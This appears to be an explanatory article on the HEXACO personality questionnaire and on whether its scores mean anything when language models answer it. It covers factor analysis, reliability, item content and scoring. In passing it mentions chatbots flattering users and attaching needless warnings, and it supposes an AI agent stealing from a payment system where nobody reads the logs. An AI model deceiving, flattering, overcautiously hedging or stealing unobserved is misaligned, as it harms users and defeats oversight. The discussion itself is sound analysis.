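# The HEXACO personality questionnaire applied to language models: dimensions, scoring and validity

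## What a personality questionnaire measures and where HEXACO came from

HEXACO is a model of human personality with six broad dimensions: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. The psychologists Kibeom Lee, of the University of Calgary, and Michael Ashton, of Brock University, developed it in the early 2000s. They also wrote a questionnaire in which people rate statements about themselves from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Psychologists have since used it in hundreds of studies. More recently, AI researchers have begun giving it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and reporting the scores as the models' personalities. Whether the scores can be read that way depends partly on what the questionnaire measures in people.

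### Traits and the evidence for them

A trait is a lasting tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way across many situations. For example, a person who snaps at waiters, colleagues and their own children year after year is irritable, while a single outburst may just be the result of a bad evening. *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?* traces the idea to the American psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought of a trait as a "neuropsychic system" underlying such consistency.

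Psychologists cannot measure a trait such as irritability directly. They infer it from behavior, such as snapping at people, or from what people report about their own behavior. They call such a trait a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that would explain what they can measure.

Each statement in a questionnaire (an "item") provides a small piece of such evidence. For example, agreeing with an item about worrying over little things counts toward anxiety, on the assumption that the respondent understands the sentence, has a history of worrying or not worrying, remembers it, and reports it more or less honestly. Other things, such as a bad week or a habit of agreeing with any statement, can produce the same answer, so one rating is weak evidence. A questionnaire therefore includes many differently worded items for each trait, in the hope that these other influences will cancel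 out and the trait's contribution will add up.

### From words to factors

Allport had counted about 18,000 English terms for describing people. To reduce such a list to a few traits worth measuring, researchers usually start from the lexical hypothesis, which holds that if a difference between people matters, speakers of a language will eventually have a word for it. Ashton, Lee and Goldberg (2007), in *The IPIP–HEXACO scales*, add that a major dimension of personality should have produced many adjectives, each describing some manifestation of it. This approach is appealing because the words come from ordinary language and were not invented by psychologists. Researchers pick out the familiar adjectives, ask a few hundred people to rate themselves or an acquaintance on each one, and look at which ratings correlate.

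They do the looking with factor analysis, a statistical method that searches for a few underlying variables behind many correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0, one answer is no help in guessing the other, and at 1 the two rise and fall in perfect step. Suppose that 500 people rate four statements, with these (invented) results:

| | Worries about small things | Gets nervous before a trip | Keeps a tidy desk | Plans before starting work |
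|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries about small things | 1 | .56 | .04 | −.03 |
| Gets nervous before a trip | .56 | 1 | .02 | .05 |
| Keeps a tidy desk | .04 | .02 | 1 | .48 |
| Plans before starting work | −.03 | .05 | .48 | 1 |

People who worry also tend to get nervous, and people with tidy desks tend to plan, but worriers are no tidier than anyone else. Two unseen variables would account for nearly all of this. Factor analysis gives each item a "loading" on each factor, which is the strength of the link between them, and when the factors are independent the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of .8 and .7 on a first factor reproduce the .56, and loadings of .8 and .6 on a second reproduce the .48. (So would other pairs of numbers. Two items fix only the product, which is one reason to have more than two per trait.)

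Researchers have to name the factors themselves, for example by looking at worry and nervousness and writing down "anxiety". They also have to decide how many factors there are, since the method will return as many as they request. Every number in the table describes differences among 500 people. With a single respondent, there would be no correlations to analyze.

### Five factors, then six

Researchers studied English first and found that its personality adjectives grouped into five factors: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Emotional Stability (the opposite of Neuroticism) and Intellect, which many psychologists call Openness. By the 1980s the field had largely settled on these "Big Five".

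In 1994, two researchers failed to find the expected Big Five among Hungarian adjectives and suggested a six-factor structure. Italian, Korean and French studies followed over the next seven years. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) report that Agreeableness repeatedly split in two. In Hungarian and Italian, the two halves took up two of the five factors, leaving none that could be interpreted as Intellect. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* reports that many of the data sets that had confirmed the Big Five also yield the six-factor pattern if the researcher extracts one more factor.

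In *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004) compared studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish and found a similar set of six factors in all seven languages. The new factor, Honesty-Humility, has words like "sincere", "fair" and "modest" at its high end and "sly", "greedy" and "pretentious" at its low end.

By then, work on the questionnaire was well under way. In *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, Lee and Ashton date the start of the work to 2000, and by 2002 they were using a provisional version with 108 items, 18 for each dimension. The version they published in 2004 had 192 items and divided each dimension into four narrower traits, or facets. Their later changes included replacing a facet that translators had found hard to translate from English. The current forms have 200, 100 and 60 items.

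HEXACO adds a sixth dimension to the Big Five and also changes how traits are divided between Agreeableness and Emotionality. Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Openness carry over nearly unchanged. In some of the English studies, irritability belonged with low Emotional Stability, and sensitivity (as against toughness) belonged with Agreeableness. In several other languages the two were swapped, and Lee and Ashton followed the pattern in those languages. A hot temper therefore lowers a person's HEXACO Agreeableness, while sentimentality raises their Emotionality. Ashton and colleagues point out that removing anger from Emotionality also avoids the pathological connotation of the word "Neuroticism".

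Statisticians call this kind of change a rotation. When a cartographer turns the grid on a map, the towns stay where they are but their coordinates change. English adjectives can also be described with the HEXACO axes. In *A Hierarchical Analysis of 1,710 English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, Ashton analyzed the self-ratings of 310 people. The five-factor solution resembled the Big Five, except that Agreeableness and Emotional Stability had rotated toward their positions in other languages. As a result, "Agreeableness" in a HEXACO study is a different quantity from "Agreeableness" in a Big Five study.

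### The dispute over the sixth dimension

Psychologists still disagree about whether the extra dimension is justified. The *European Journal of Personality* published a special issue on the question in 2020. According to Replication Index's *The Structure of Agreeableness* (2020), Ashton and Lee argued there for replacing the Big Five, while several prominent colleagues defended it.

Ashton and Lee's side has evidence from behavior as well as from the word studies. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* describes Honesty-Humility as active cooperation, meaning that a person doesn't exploit others even when they could. HEXACO Agreeableness is reactive cooperation, meaning that a person keeps cooperating despite misgivings about the other party. For example, somebody can be patient with rude colleagues and still pad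 their expenses. Research on workplace delinquency, crime, cheating and revenge has found that the two dimensions relate differently to behavior.

Critics reply that Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness aren't distinct enough. Replication Index's *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (2020) used answers to the 100-item form to test how well a five-factor and a six-factor model reproduced the correlations among its facets. They did about equally well, scoring .927 and .926 respectively on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. But in the six-factor model, Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness correlated at .49, which is high for two supposedly separate dimensions. Modesty, a facet of Honesty-Humility, was more closely tied to two Agreeableness facets, gentleness and flexibility, than to sincerity and the other Honesty-Humility facets. The post calls choosing between the models "a relatively minor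 stylistic choice", since a Big Five researcher can keep Honesty-Humility as a narrower cluster within a broad Agreeableness factor.

In *Study Report*, Over compared the Big Five and HEXACO using new data from 343 Americans who answered 149 items. The fifth factor explained a little over 5% of the variation in their answers. The sixth explained less than half as much, and the seventh and eighth explained almost as much as the sixth, so there was a natural place to stop after five factors but not after six. Over then used both models to predict 66 facts about the participants' lives. The average correlation between prediction and fact was .191 for the Big Five and .198 for HEXACO, a difference that could easily be chance. HEXACO did better on some outcomes where one would expect it to, such as having been arrested (.14 against zero) and having cheated on a partner (.09 against zero). These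 correlations are small and based on few cases. Only about 12 of the 228 people in each training sample had been arrested. The Big Five better predicted giving to charity, even though that seems closely related to Honesty-Humility.

Ashton and colleagues found a drop after the sixth factor, so a drop after the fifth doesn't really settle how many dimensions there are. In their sample of 411 American adults, the sixth factor of the HEXACO questionnaire accounted for as much variation as 1.6 facets, and the seventh for only 0.9. Each result depends partly on the items used. Lee and Ashton wrote theirs to form six clusters, while Over's pool grew out of an existing Big Five test, though it also included new items on honesty and manipulation. *Measures Versus Constructs, Construct Sampling Versus Structure, and Big Versus Little Traits* (2020) makes the general point that the choice of traits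 to sample affects the structure a researcher finds. The choice of items also affects how separate the dimensions look. When Ashton and colleagues assembled a free alternative to the questionnaire, Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness correlated at .49 in the first draft. After they replaced items that were related to both dimensions, the correlation fell to .41.

This is why the word studies matter so much to the case for six dimensions, since dictionaries weren't written to support a theory of personality. Even in those studies, six isn't the only defensible number. *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014) pooled 11 of them and found a common core of three components. *Two, Five, Six, Eight (Thousand)* (2020) argues that debating the number of dimensions is no longer useful, and that researchers who want a short list should choose the one that best represents the traits they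 care about. That is a reasonable argument for using HEXACO to study honesty, whether or not six is the true number.

### Reliability and validity

The reliability of any questionnaire is how consistent its results are, and psychologists estimate it in two main ways.

Cronbach's alpha measures consistency across items on one occasion. In its simplest form it depends on only two things, the number of items *k* and the average correlation between them *r*:

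alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The Honesty-Humility scale that Ashton and colleagues examined had 32 items with an average correlation of .22, which gives an alpha of 7.04 / 7.82, or .90. Much of that is due to the number of items. Ten items with the same average correlation would reach only .74. A scale can therefore have a high alpha even when its items are only weakly related.

The retest correlation measures consistency over time by correlating people's scores from two sittings of the same questionnaire. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, tested 416 people twice, about 13 days apart. The median correlation was .88 for the six dimensions and .65 for single items, which shows how much averaging over items improves reliability. Alpha and the retest correlation can also differ. For the unconventionality facet, alpha was only .54 while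 the retest correlation was .78. Its four items correlate only weakly with one another, but people answer them in much the same way two weeks later.

Validity is how far a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test that scored honesty by counting the letters in a person's surname would be almost perfectly reliable, because a person's score would rarely change over time or between examiners, but it would not measure honesty. An unreliable test can't be valid, however, because inconsistent scores are unlikely to correlate with anything else. This is why Henry and colleagues call reliability an upper bound for validity.

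Evidence of validity has to come from outside the respondent's own answers. Often, a second person who knows the respondent well fills in the questionnaire about them. For the HEXACO dimensions, Henry and colleagues list correlations between the two sets of ratings from .46 for Honesty-Humility to .61 for Emotionality. These correlations are respectable but still allow for considerable disagreement between the two raters.

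### Why give the test to a language model

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) chose HEXACO over the Big Five mainly because Honesty-Humility, the H in the name, is relevant to AI safety and deception. If the questionnaire could identify models inclined to deceive, it would be a very easy safety test to run. But it would have to be valid, and *Measure what Matters* (2025) states that valid trait scores should be consistently reflected in what a model chooses to do.

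Other researchers use the questionnaire for different purposes. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) recreates a HEXACO study with simulated people, which bears on whether they could replace human participants. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) has models fill in the questionnaire about a hypothetical candidate, telling them only the candidate's sex. It then compares the difference between the ratings of male and female candidates with the difference between real men and women.

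Earlier work had given some reason to expect sensible-looking answers from language models. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) extracted the similarities between personality adjectives from language models and ran the traditional factor analysis on them. The first three factors closely matched those from human ratings of 435 adjectives, with coefficients of .89, .79 and .79, where 1 is a perfect match, but Neuroticism and Openness emerged only weakly. Language models have therefore learned a good deal from text about which traits go together in people. A program with that knowledge can coherently describe a modest person or a greedy one without being either. This isn't a problem for the gender audit, which is meant to measure the models' picture of other people. But a safety researcher who takes a high Honesty-Humility score as a sign that a model won't deceive its users needs the answers to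 reflect a tendency that also governs what the model does outside the questionnaire.

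## The six dimensions and what their items assume about the respondent

The shortest current form of the questionnaire has ten items for each dimension. In *The HEXACO–60*, Ashton and Lee (2009) chose them from the 100-item form, keeping two or three items per facet that were closely related to their own dimension and only weakly to the other five. Most students finish the form in under ten minutes. The paper lists all 60 items, so readers can check what a respondent needs to have, or to have done, to answer them.

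Researchers also know in some detail what the scores predict in people. *The Nomological Net of the HEXACO Model of Personality* pooled 3,893 effect sizes from 436 samples and found that each dimension was linked to its own kind of outcome: Honesty-Humility to exploitation, Emotionality to insecurity, Extraversion to sociality, Agreeableness to obstruction, Conscientiousness to duty and Openness to exploration.

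### Honesty-Humility

The four facets of Honesty-Humility are sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. In *Scale Descriptions*, Lee and Ashton describe high scorers as people who avoid manipulating others for gain, feel little temptation to break rules, don't care about luxury and claim no special status. Low scorers flatter people to get what they want, break rules for profit and think of themselves as important. One sincerity item is about refusing to use flattery to get a raise, and one modesty item is about deserving more respect than the average person.

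Honesty-Humility predicts whether people will cheat for real money. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies with 5,002 responses. In most of them, participants rolled a die or tossed a coin in private and received a few euros if they reported a particular result. The experimenters couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but they knew how often an honest person would win. If *p* is the chance of winning honestly and *d* is the share of people prepared to lie, the share who claim the prize should be

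*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

In one of the studies, the chance of winning was a quarter and half of the participants claimed the money, which puts *d* at a third. Across all 16 studies, *d* was about 26%. The estimate was 38.1% for people one standard deviation below the average in Honesty-Humility and 14.8% for people one standard deviation above it (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). Each increase of one standard deviation went with roughly half the odds of lying (an odds ratio of 0.53, where 1 would mean no relationship). None of the other five dimensions had a clear link with cheating.

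The link was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the die roll. This makes it less likely that participants were just acting in line with what they had recently written about themselves.

Acquaintances have more trouble judging at least one part of Honesty-Humility, the sincerity facet. Heckman (2022), in *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*, summarizes Lee and Ashton's research on the 100-item form, in which nearly 2,900 students rated themselves and were each rated by a close acquaintance. The correlation between the two ratings averaged .42 across facets but was only .20 for sincerity, the lowest of any facet. This makes some sense, since a skilled flatterer's friends may not know about the flattery.

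The items assume that the respondent has a job, money or at least a use for it, and a place in some social order. A chatbot has no bank account or possessions. If it answers literally, it will agree that having a lot of money is unimportant to it and deny that luxury goods would give it pleasure. Both answers raise its greed avoidance score, so it gets the same score as a monk who had given away a fortune, even though it has given up nothing.

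### Emotionality

High scorers on Emotionality are afraid of physical danger, worry under stress, want emotional support and feel strong attachments to other people. Low scorers are tough, calm and self-reliant, and feel detached from others. The facets are fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. One item is about being afraid to travel in bad weather, and another is about feeling like crying when other people cry. Because the dimension includes empathy, a high score isn't simply a sign of poor adjustment.

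The best-known finding about Emotionality is a large difference between the sexes. In Ashton and Lee's sample of 936 Canadian students, women averaged 3.64 out of 5 and men 2.93. Psychologists express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and usually call 0.8 large. The gap was 1.23 among these students and 0.96 among 734 adults in Oregon. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the average woman in the Oregon sample scored higher than about five men in six. Heckman reports a gap of 1.28 when acquaintances rated the students, slightly larger than the 1.23 in the same students' ratings of themselves, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to women being more willing to admit to fear and sentiment.

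Emotionality is the dimension that depends most on having a body and a family. A respondent must be able to get hurt to fear icy roads, and must have a close friend to be upset when one leaves for a year. A respondent with no body, no tears and nobody to miss, taking every item literally, would strongly disagree with the six items about fear, worry, need and attachment, and strongly agree with the four about staying calm and managing alone. It would score 1, the lowest possible. Lee and Ashton describe people at the low end of the fearfulness scale as "relatively tough, brave, and insensitive to physical pain", but bravery makes little sense as a description of something that can't be injured.

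### Extraversion

Extraversion covers social self-esteem, social boldness, sociability and liveliness. High scorers like themselves, are confident in front of a group, enjoy parties and conversation, and have plenty of energy. Low scorers think they are unpopular, feel awkward when attention is on them and are less cheerful than other people. One item is about often speaking on behalf of a group, and another is about always making friends first in a new place.

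*Predicting Psychological and Subjective Well-Being From Personality* (Anglim, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) combined 462 samples totaling 334,567 people and found that Extraversion was the HEXACO dimension most strongly related to well-being. Part of this relationship may be built into the questionnaire, because the well-being measures included self-acceptance and one of Extraversion's self-esteem items is about being reasonably satisfied with oneself. In Ashton and Lee's student sample, Extraversion also correlated at −.51 with Big Five Neuroticism, so more extraverted students tended to be less prone to distress.

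Acquaintances can easily judge at least one facet of Extraversion, social boldness, because they can see who talks in a group. According to Heckman, their ratings agreed with self-ratings more on this facet than on any other, at .53.

Most of the Extraversion items describe a person who enters rooms, joins groups, becomes popular or unpopular, and has good and bad days. A chatbot does talk, but a typical one only replies when a user writes to it. Whether it "makes the first move" in a social situation depends on how a company has built the product, so a truthful answer would be little evidence of how outgoing the model was. The items fit an AI agent in a group chat better, since it can stay quiet or speak up.

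### Agreeableness, anger and the altruism facet

The facets of Agreeableness (versus Anger) are forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility and patience. High scorers forgive people who have wronged them, judge others leniently, compromise and keep their temper. Low scorers hold grudges, criticize, defend their opinions stubbornly and get angry quickly when mistreated. One item is about rarely holding a grudge, even after a serious wrong, and another is about arguing as a first reaction to being told one is mistaken.

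The word studies grouped irritability with Agreeableness and sentimentality with Emotionality, and Lee and Ashton have a theory of why. As Heckman explains it, Honesty-Humility, Emotionality and Agreeableness represent three forms of altruism. Honesty-Humility (active cooperation) and Agreeableness (reactive cooperation) both support reciprocal altruism, the exchange of help between people who may not be related. Emotionality is a tendency to prevent harm to oneself and one's kin.

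On this theory, anger is a response to unfair treatment. Quick-tempered people and people who bear grudges both give up on cooperation early, which is why the two traits go together. *Associations of HEXACO and dark traits with power and gender harassment* similarly describes HEXACO Agreeableness as self-regulation under provocation. Sentimentality and fear go together because both protect a family. A parent who hates long separations and a parent who won't drive in a storm are both keeping their children close and safe. Researchers devised this theory to interpret groupings that factor analysis had already found, so those groupings aren't independent evidence for it.

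(The remaining three dimensions have a simpler interpretation. Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Openness represent engagement in social life, in work and in ideas.)

Lee and Ashton added a 25th facet, altruism versus antagonism, for sympathy and soft-heartedness toward others. Low scorers aren't upset by the prospect of hurting people. Under the theory that all three dimensions are forms of altruism, this facet should be related to each of them, and Heckman reports loadings in the .30s and .40s on all three. Lee and Ashton therefore call it "interstitial" and don't count it toward any dimension. The 100-item form has 16 items for each dimension and four for altruism. The 60-item form has no altruism items, so a safety researcher who chooses it loses the facet most directly concerned with reluctance to harm others.

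The cheating studies support separating patience from honesty. Big Five Agreeableness, which covers some of both, predicted less cheating, with an odds ratio of 0.75. When Heck and colleagues included Honesty-Humility in the analysis, the ratio moved to 0.97, or practically no relationship. HEXACO Agreeableness had only a weak association with cheating to begin with, at 0.91, and the data were inconclusive about whether it was real.

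Some of these items suit a chatbot well. Users often tell it that it is wrong, and it can argue, check its work or give in. The items on forgiveness fit less well, because forgiving someone requires remembering an injury. Unless the product stores memories, a chatbot that a user insults on Monday has no record of the insult on Tuesday. If it truthfully reports that it bears no grudges, its Agreeableness score goes up, even though it has forgotten the insult rather than forgiven it. Three more items are about whether others say or think the respondent is too critical, too stubborn or quick-tempered, and people can draw on years of such remarks to answer them.

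### Conscientiousness

Conscientiousness is the dimension that transfers most easily to language models. Its facets are organization, diligence, perfectionism and prudence. High scorers plan their time, work hard toward goals, check for mistakes and think before they decide. Low scorers avoid difficult tasks, tolerate errors and act on impulse. One item is about paying little attention to small details, and another is about doing only the minimum work needed to get by. A programmer could have an opinion on whether either describes the AI that writes their code.

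Conscientiousness lasts for years in people. The Oregon adults took a Big Five test in 1994 and answered the HEXACO items nine years later, and their Conscientiousness scores on the two tests correlated at .58. The correlation was .75 among students who took both tests in a single session, so the nine-year gap reduced the agreement by less than one might expect, though the two samples also differed in age.

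Conscientiousness was less useful for predicting dishonesty. Lee and Ashton had argued that people low in both Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness would be "doubly inclined toward criminal behaviour", because they are exploitative and impulsive. They expected something similar of people low in both Honesty-Humility and Emotionality, who are greedy and have little fear. Heck and colleagues tested whether either combination mattered in the cheating games and found evidence against both. However, a private die roll for a few euros isn't much like a crime, and fear of punishment might matter more when people can be punished.

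The full organization scale emphasizes physical surroundings, so it assumes that the respondent has a room or a desk to keep tidy. The two organization items on the 60-item form are about planning ahead and having difficulties at work because of disorganization, and neither requires a room. The questionnaire also assumes, less obviously, that effort is tiring. Pushing oneself very hard is admirable in a person because they get tired and would often prefer to stop. A model can spend more computation on a task, but its developer or user pays for that computation and often sets the amount.

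### Openness to Experience

High scorers on Openness are absorbed by art and nature, curious about many subjects, imaginative and interested in unusual ideas and people. Low scorers are unimpressed by most art, feel little intellectual curiosity and avoid creative pursuits. The facets are aesthetic appreciation, inquisitiveness, creativity and unconventionality. The first item on the form is about being bored by a visit to an art gallery, and another is about finding it boring to discuss philosophy.

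Openness scores were even more stable over the nine years than Conscientiousness scores, with a correlation of .71 between the Big Five and HEXACO versions. Heck and colleagues found moderate evidence that Openness, among other dimensions, is unrelated to cheating, so a high score is no reason to infer good character.

Several of the Openness to Experience items are about how a person uses free time, such as by visiting a gallery. Chatbots discuss philosophy and write songs and stories every day, but they work only on request and have no free time. The item about never having enjoyed looking through an encyclopedia is the strangest for a language model, because its developers have almost certainly trained it on one.

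### Sorting the 60 items

Each item fits into one of three groups. The first group contains items about conduct that already occurs in a model's conversations or tasks, such as flattery, attention to detail and arguing when corrected, as well as opinions it might express. A researcher could compare the model's answers to these items with transcripts. The second group contains items about situations that models don't normally face but that a researcher could stage, such as the offer of a bribe. The third contains items that don't refer to anything in a model's case, because they depend on a body, possessions, friends, a remembered past, or a feeling that need not show in anything the model does.

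The table gives the count for each dimension, with the numbers of the items on the 60-item form in brackets.

| Dimension | Own conduct | Only hypothetical | No referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 5 (6, 24, 30, 48, 54) | 3 (12, 36, 60) | 2 (18, 42) |
| Emotionality | 2 (41, 59) | 1 (53) | 7 (5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 47) |
| Extraversion | 1 (46) | 4 (10, 16, 34, 58) | 5 (4, 22, 28, 40, 52) |
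| Agreeableness | 5 (33, 39, 45, 51, 57) | 0 | 5 (3, 9, 15, 21, 27) |
| Conscientiousness | 9 (2, 8, 14, 20, 26, 32, 38, 44, 56) | 0 | 1 (50) |
| Openness | 6 (7, 13, 19, 43, 49, 55) | 0 | 4 (1, 25, 31, 37) |
| Total | 28 | 8 | 24 |

Many of these placements are debatable. Item 6, about using flattery to get a raise, counts as conduct here because models do flatter people, but a stricter reader would call it hypothetical because no model is up for a raise. Item 25, about attending a classical concert, is listed as lacking a referent but could also be called hypothetical, since it begins by supposing that the respondent has the opportunity. Worry is also hard to place. A model that attaches needless warnings to every answer behaves somewhat like a worrier, and if that counts as worry, items 11 and 35 belong in the first column.

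Readers would probably disagree most about five items on what other people say or think of the respondent (9, 15, 21, 37 and 50). Read literally, these items require the respondent to have a reputation and remember it. They can also be read as indirect descriptions of the respondent's own conduct, covering criticism, stubbornness, temper, imagination and perfectionism. This second reading changes the totals to 33, 8 and 19, and all ten Conscientiousness items then apply to a model.

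Neither change affects the contrast between dimensions. Conscientiousness items are mostly about work, which models do, while Emotionality and Extraversion items are mostly about a life that models don't have. The six scores in a profile therefore differ greatly in how well their items apply to a model, whether or not the model has traits for them to measure.

A model may not answer the items literally. It may answer as a typical person would, claiming to have friends and a fear of storms, or it may choose "neutral" wherever an item doesn't apply. These approaches give different scores, and the choice matters most for Emotionality, where answering every item literally gives a 1 and answering "neutral" to every item gives a 3.

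### What a hypothetical answer can reveal

A defender of the questionnaire can reply that people answer hypothetical questions too. Item 12 is about being willing to steal a million dollars if one could never get caught, and very few respondents have had a safe opportunity to do that. A disposition is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. A glass that has never left the cupboard is still fragile. A model might likewise be disposed to steal or not to steal, and its answer might reveal which.

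For people, this reply is a good one. Heck and colleagues mention this item because items like it might make the link between Honesty-Humility and cheating trivial. The questionnaire might merely pick out people who admit to being dishonest, so the researchers looked at the facets separately. The odds ratios were 0.63 for fairness, which includes the million-dollar item, 0.64 for modesty, 0.66 for sincerity and 0.67 for greed avoidance. Each facet still contributed something when all four were in the same analysis. The facet scores are rough, with only two or three items each. But wanting people to know how important one is has no obvious connection with lying about a die, and it predicted lying about as well as admitting that one would steal. A person's answer about the million dollars is part of a broader pattern that includes what they do when money is at stake.

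A plausible reason is that respondents have the same wants when they fill in the form as when they roll the die. They know what a million dollars would do for them. They have also received too much change in a shop and either mentioned it or kept quiet, which gives them some experience for estimating how they would act with more at stake.

The item about stealing a million dollars if one could never get caught needs its conditions spelled out before it can apply to a model. An AI agent with access to a company's payment system could steal by transferring money, and "never get caught" might mean that nobody will read the logs. The motive is harder to specify, because the agent could use money to buy more computing time for its task, but a million dollars in itself would be of no use to it. If a researcher staged such a situation convincingly and the agent left the money alone, that would be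 some evidence about its disposition.

A model's answer of "strongly disagree" on a questionnaire is much weaker evidence, because training could produce that answer whether or not the model would transfer the money. Models learn from text full of condemnations of theft, and developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of. The answer could still describe the model accurately, but the answer alone can't show whether it does. The human studies don't help, because they linked people's answers to people's actions.

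Some researchers have therefore replaced self-description with concrete choices. *Measure what Matters* uses scenes from police work, each with six reasonable responses, one for each dimension. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote scenes for 20 behavioral patterns, including the four Honesty-Humility facets. They found that models' questionnaire scores differed from their choices by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

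The comparison with the glass works only for items whose test conditions someone can specify, such as those about bribes or theft. For the item about feeling like crying when others cry, they would first have to suppose that the model had eyes, tears and a sense of another person's grief, and an answer based on that would describe an imagined person.

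## From answers to scores: reversed items, averages and the scoring key

Researchers turn answers into scores with simple arithmetic, whether the respondent is a person or a language model. A mistake in the few lines of code that do this can make an honest respondent look dishonest, and the wrong score will still look plausible.

### The three forms

The longest form of the questionnaire has 200 items, eight for each facet. The 100-item form has four per facet, and the 60-item form has two or three. In *HEXACO-PI-R Materials for Researchers*, Lee and Ashton recommend the 100-item form for most studies and the 60-item form when time is very short. Nearly all undergraduates finish the 100-item form within 20 minutes. Time matters much less with a language model, so the main reason for using the 60-item form doesn't apply. The 60-item form is still easier to get than the 200-item form, which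 researchers have to request from Lee and Ashton.

Each form has a self-report version and an observer-report version, in which the respondent rates another person, such as a friend or spouse.

Ashton and Lee compared scores on the 60 items they had selected with scores on the longest form. Among Canadian students, the two sets of scores correlated between .91 and .94, partly because the forms share items. Average scores for Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness were about 0.15 points higher on the short form. Comparing a model's 60-item score with human averages from a longer form is therefore likely to introduce a discrepancy of about that size.

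### The scoring procedure

Agreement doesn't always mean more of the trait. A person who agrees that they would steal a million dollars should get a lower Honesty-Humility score, so the researcher has to turn the answer around before averaging. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record each answer as a number from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").
2. Recode each reverse-keyed item as 6 minus the answer, so that 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2 and 3 stays the same.
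3. Average the items within each facet, if facet scores are needed.
4. Average all ten items within each dimension.

The scoring key lists which items belong to each dimension and which to reverse. On the 60-item form, it reverses 29 items: six of the ten items each for Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness, five for Openness, and four for each of the other three dimensions. The table applies the key to an invented respondent's Honesty-Humility answers, with R marking the reversed items.

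| Item | Subject | Facet | Answer | After recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not using flattery to get a raise | Sincerity | 5 | 5 |
| 12R | Stealing a million dollars | Fairness | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | Not caring much about being rich | Greed avoidance | 4 | 4 |
| 24R | Deserving more respect than average | Modesty | 2 | 4 |
| 30R | Laughing at bad jokes to get something | Sincerity | 2 | 4 |
| 36 | Never taking a bribe | Fairness | 5 | 5 |
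| 42R | Enjoying luxury goods | Greed avoidance | 2 | 4 |
| 48R | Wanting to be known as important | Modesty | 3 | 3 |
| 54 | Not faking friendship for favors | Sincerity | 4 | 4 |
| 60R | Being tempted by counterfeit money | Fairness | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | | 29 | 43 |

The correct score is 43 / 10, or 4.3. If the script doesn't reverse the reversed items, the score is 2.9, which changes the label from "high" to "low" when the researcher divides the scale at 3. The error is largest for respondents with strong views, because an unreversed 1 is off by four points and an unreversed 2 by two, while a 3 is the same either way.

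The respondent's facet scores are 4.33 for sincerity, 5 for fairness, 4 for greed avoidance and 3.5 for modesty. Under the scoring key, the dimension score is the average of all ten items, which is 4.3. Averaging the four facet scores gives 4.21, because it counts modesty's two items as heavily as sincerity's three. On the 100-item form every facet has four items, so both methods give the same score.

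### Why test makers reverse items

If every item were forward-keyed, a person who agreed with everything would get the highest score on every trait. To prevent this, the psychologist Rensis Likert proposed in 1932 that half of the items should refer to the opposite end of the scale, according to *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), a literature review. Someone who agrees with everything then scores near the middle.

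Psychologists call this habit of agreeing "acquiescence". *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, in which people automatically accept a statement as they read it and need further effort to reconsider it. In this account, respondents who lack the ability or motivation to reconsider just agree.

Close to half the items in the 60-item form are reversed, as Likert advised. A person who answered 5 to every item would score 3.0 on Openness, 2.6 on Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness, and 3.4 on the other three dimensions. The facets are less well balanced, since both forgivingness items and both sociability items are forward-keyed, while both modesty items and all three prudence items are reverse-keyed. The same person would therefore look extremely forgiving and sociable, and extremely immodest and rash. Even with equal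 numbers of forward and reversed items, the correction would be perfect only if both kinds attracted the same amount of indiscriminate agreement, as *Measuring single constructs by single items* points out.

Reversed items also help distinguish people at the lower end of a trait. An introvert will disagree with a strongly worded item about always making friends first thing in a new place, but so will a person of average sociability. An item describing shy behavior is more likely to distinguish the two.

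Acquiescence can seriously distort results when researchers ignore it. In *True or False?*, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019) gave 12,987 Brazilian students a questionnaire on five broad traits similar to the Big Five, with equal numbers of forward and reversed items. They scored the two kinds of items separately for each trait. The two scores should have correlated strongly if both kinds measured the same trait, but the average correlation was only .26.

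They then estimated each student's tendency to agree by averaging the raw answers to 54 pairs of opposite statements. A student who responds only to content should average about 3, since agreeing with one statement in a pair means disagreeing with the other. After the researchers subtracted each student's average from that student's answers, the correlation between the forward and reversed scores rose to .70. Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency across items, fell from .75 to .66 for the forward items and from .77 to .66 for the reversed ones, because part of the apparent consistency had come from the habit of agreeing.

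The researchers also had the students' scores on standardized language tests. Before the correction, the average correlation with those scores was .08 for the forward items and .21 for the reversed items. Afterward, both were .17. Students who agree with everything tend to do slightly worse at school. Their agreement gave them undeserved points on the forward items, which hid some of the relationship between personality and achievement, and lowered their scores on the reversed items, which exaggerated it.

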